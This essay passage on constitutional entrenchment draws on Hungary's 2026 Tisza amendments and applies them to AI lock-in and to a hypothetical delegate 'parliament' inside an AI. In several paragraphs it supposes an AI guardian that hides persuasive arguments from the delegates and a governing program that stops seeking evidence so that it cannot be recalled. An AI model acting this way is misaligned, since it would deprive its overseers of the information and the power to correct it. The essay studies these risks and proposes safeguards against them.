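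In April 2026 Fidesz's successor, Péter Magyar's Tisza party, also won a two-thirds majority, taking 70% of the seats with 54% of the votes. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that in 2022 Fidesz had turned the same share of the votes into 67.8% of the seats. If seats had matched votes, Tisza could have formed a government but couldn't have amended the constitution or the cardinal laws. Fidesz's entrenchment gave way because the electoral system that had made it possible also enlarged Tisza's majority.

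Tisza passed the 17th Amendment to Hungary's constitution on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session (Spike, 2026, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*). President Tamás Sulyok, whom the old majority had elected, signed it even though it ended his own term (Euronews, 2026, *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate*).

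| What Fidesz left behind | What the 17th Amendment did |
|---|---|
| Cardinal laws on about 35 subjects | Returned taxes, public finances, state property and farmland to ordinary majorities |
| A president elected in 2024 | Ended his term at once |
| 15 constitutional judges | Removed four through an age limit of 70 and left the other 11 |
| A supreme court president chosen against judges' wishes | Left his removal to a procedure that judges would have to start |
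| A Budget Council that could veto the budget | Abolished the veto |
| Constitutional limits on the rights of sexual minorities and homeless people | Left them in force |

Fidesz's appointees on the Budget Council could have helped bring down the new government by vetoing its budget, because the president may dissolve parliament if it hasn't adopted one by the end of March.

Even a two-thirds vote can't undo everything. ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* describes how Fidesz used foundations, which it wrote into the constitution in 2020, to transfer public assets to its allies. The 17th Amendment created an office to recover public property that people acquired or used unlawfully, but recovering property takes longer than repealing a law. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) adds that the new government inherited an empty treasury and abandoned democratic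 habits.

Tisza's reforms also fit Elster's later view. The amendment bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from standing again, and Gizińska counts 22 of Fidesz's 52 members who will have to leave. Tisza, a new party, loses far less. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, support many of the changes but criticise the term limit, and note that the public had only five days to comment on the whole package. A contributor to the legal website Verfassungsblog (2026) defends the amendment as an exceptional and temporary step towards a new constitution. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, is due to discuss the president's removal on 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*.

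Work on the new constitution has only just begun. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, reports that on 4 December the government published a bill on how to prepare it. A 40-member body would advise the government. The governing party would name ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, and smaller parties, civil groups, lawyers and academics the rest. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and end in a referendum. Bódog (2026), in *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet*, points out that voters could reject the new constitution. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), published in the pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet, argues that the present rules could easily make the referendum invalid.

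Tisza also wants a more proportional electoral system, so that no single party can win a constitutional majority again, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). This would make it harder to repeat what Fidesz did in 2010 and Tisza did in 2026, so any mistakes in the new constitution could last much longer.

By analogy, suppose bloc A reaches 67 seats once and requires the votes of two-thirds of the delegates to change its spending plan. If its share later falls to 45, B and C can't change the plan with their 55 votes. Delegates still vote in every session, but not on the AI's budget. Molnár (2026) reports in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* that Tisza's government gave a similar reason for cutting the cardinal laws. It said they restricted ordinary majorities too widely, and that only subjects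 essential to a stable constitutional democracy, such as the right to vote, should keep the two-thirds rule.

### When a mistake could last for millions of years

Hungarians corrected some of Fidesz's choices after 16 years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set them up. Such institutions could preserve liberal democracy, which might not last that long without them, but they could equally preserve badly chosen values. The paper's examples of possible goals include both making civilisation's decisions democratically and making sure that people revere a particular religion.

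Human constitutions have had rough forms of correction that no drafter planned, such as revolts and the deaths of rulers. If advanced AI removes these, an unwise rule is unlikely to be corrected unless it includes a way to change it.

A guardian might also protect voting in a way that defeats its purpose. One way to keep an AI's values fixed, which *AGI and Lock-in* describes as extreme, is to prevent any reasoning that could plausibly change them, even if this halts progress in philosophy. If the guardian expected a new argument to persuade the delegates to stop voting, it could keep that argument from them. The delegates would still meet, but they would learn only things that couldn't threaten the parliament.

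Stability doesn't have to be this rigid. The paper notes that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. By analogy, the AI could resist accidents, outside attacks and gradual drift while still obeying the delegates. The paper also acknowledges that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could never change.

### Lock-in escape velocity

An arrangement may also become permanent without anyone planning it. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines leaders of a world government who can keep power for only ten years. They use that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, then use those 20 years to secure a further 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders never need the means to rule for ever, as long as each period gives them enough time to prepare a longer one.

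If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 20 periods add up to more than ten million years. Leaders with a 90% chance of getting through each period would have about a 12% chance of getting through all 20. If every period lasted ten years, they would have to get through more than a million periods to cover the same time, and their chance would be practically zero.

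Fidesz won four elections in a row and used its power to make the next one easier to win, but it didn't make itself impossible to vote out. Rulers with AI might have better tools for keeping themselves in power.

MacAskill adds that the whole world might commit only to a minimal set of norms, which then lead step by step to much more thorough lock-in. Protecting voting could have the same effect. A guardian with authority over a few rules may conclude that it also needs authority over budgets, and then over the evidence delegates see, to protect those same rules.

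### Three designs

Holmes's argument suggests protecting only a minimal core of rules, those that must stay in force for later votes to be real. The core might include regular votes, seats for every value system the AI finds plausible, and a ban on decisions that leave nothing for later votes to decide. Ordinary or special majorities could still change everything else, including the budget and the voting method.

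However, a short core can miss a lot. Schupmann's *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism* describes how Fidesz weakened courts, the press and universities while keeping at least the appearance of political rights. The threat would be hard to detect under theories that defend only those rights. Schupmann therefore wants constitutions to entrench basic liberal rights too, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. But a longer list binds later generations more tightly, and Schupmann admits that someone has to explain why its values would still bind people who no longer saw them as their own. The 2026 election offers some support for a short core, because voters removed Fidesz through the elections it had left in place. But they needed a landslide to undo its laws.

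Even a short core could contain a mistake. If it required seats to follow the AI's credences, and later delegates found a better way to represent value systems, the core would prevent them from adopting it.

Temporary constitutions avoid lock-in by expiring. MacAskill suggests that once someone has built aligned, human-level AI, the leading country could call a global convention and give it one month to write a constitution. The convention might adopt one that lasts only a year, then negotiate another, and repeat this for as long as people need to think. A parliament inside an AI could similarly let its rules expire and renegotiate them every ten sessions.

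Jacob Watts, a reader who commented on MacAskill's post, objected that this could be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month, then a year, then longer. If each constitution lasts twice as long as the last, starting at ten sessions, the first 10,230 sessions have only ten constitutions, compared with 1,023 if every constitution lasts ten sessions. A limit on the length of each term would prevent the slide, but that limit would have to be permanent, so the parliament would again have a protected core, consisting of one rule.

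Watts also doubted that the process would work as smoothly as it does in MacAskill's example of rulers extending their power. Those rulers want the same thing throughout, whereas people who are still deliberating may change their minds about whether to continue.

The default when delegates fail to agree on a renewal matters even more. If the parliament then closes, bloc A can abolish voting by refusing to renew, and a two-thirds requirement would make this worse, since any 34 delegates could block renewal. If the old rules continue, nobody can end voting this way, but the deadline is then little more than a reminder to review them. Fourteen American states, for example, ask voters every 10 to 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention, and the constitution stays in force if they vote no.

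The remaining design lets delegates end voting, but only by unanimous votes repeated over a long period. This fits Waldron's distinction between giving in to temptation and changing one's mind. A majority tempted by its lead can't end voting without the other blocs' agreement, but delegates who have all changed their minds, as Bridget did, can eventually end it.

Repeating the vote protects only against temporary errors. Suppose each vote has a 1% chance of being held while a temporary mistake has persuaded everyone. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of five in a row is one in ten billion. But if the delegates also have a one-in-1,000 chance of all sharing a lasting flaw, perhaps because they run on the same underlying model, no number of votes will reduce the risk below one in 1,000. A could also try to create unanimity by removing everyone who disagrees, so the rule should count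 every value system that had seats when the process began.

| Design | What later delegates can change | How voting could still end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal protected core | Everything outside the core | Only if the guardian fails | A mistake in the core is permanent |
| Renewable constitution | All the rules, at each renewal | Through a failed renewal, if the old rules lapse | Terms may grow until renewal hardly matters |
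| Unanimous, repeated and delayed votes | Everything, if all agree for long enough | Through lasting agreement | One delegate can block it, and shared errors pass |

The designs can work together. A parliament could renew its detailed rules every ten sessions, keep the old ones when it couldn't agree, and allow changes to the core only by repeated unanimous votes.

### If every delegate agrees

Suppose the delegates have voted unanimously to end voting, many times over many years. No minority is overruled, so the usual objection to abolition disappears. Sessions also use resources, and some delegates may think voting is wrong in itself. Mill's remark about releasing one another from an agreement seems to apply.

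However, Mill limited it to agreements that concern no third party. The AI's decisions affect people who have no seat and value systems nobody has thought of yet, so even a unanimous vote of today's delegates would leave them out.

Keeping the parliament also takes few resources when everyone agrees. Suppose it uses 0.1% of the AI's resources, and the ability to reverse a mistaken decision to stop voting would save 10% of them. Keeping the parliament is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that delegates would later want to reverse that decision. This is a low threshold for an AI that might act for millions of years, so a parliament would need an unusually strong reason to think that its members had nothing left to learn.

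The delegates could instead adjourn without abolishing future votes. They might let a program carry out their agreed plan while the AI kept updating its credences, and any value system whose credence reached 5% could call the parliament back. Kira's imaginary parliament works in a similar way, since she convenes it only when she is unsure. Adjourning would satisfy delegates who object to wasted sessions, though not those who object to the possibility of another vote.

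An adjournment carries the risk that MacAskill describes. A program that governs alone for ten sessions could make a recall less likely, for example by no longer looking for evidence that might raise a rival's credence. The delegates should therefore adjourn only if something outside the program's control calculates the credences and can stop the program when a recall is due.
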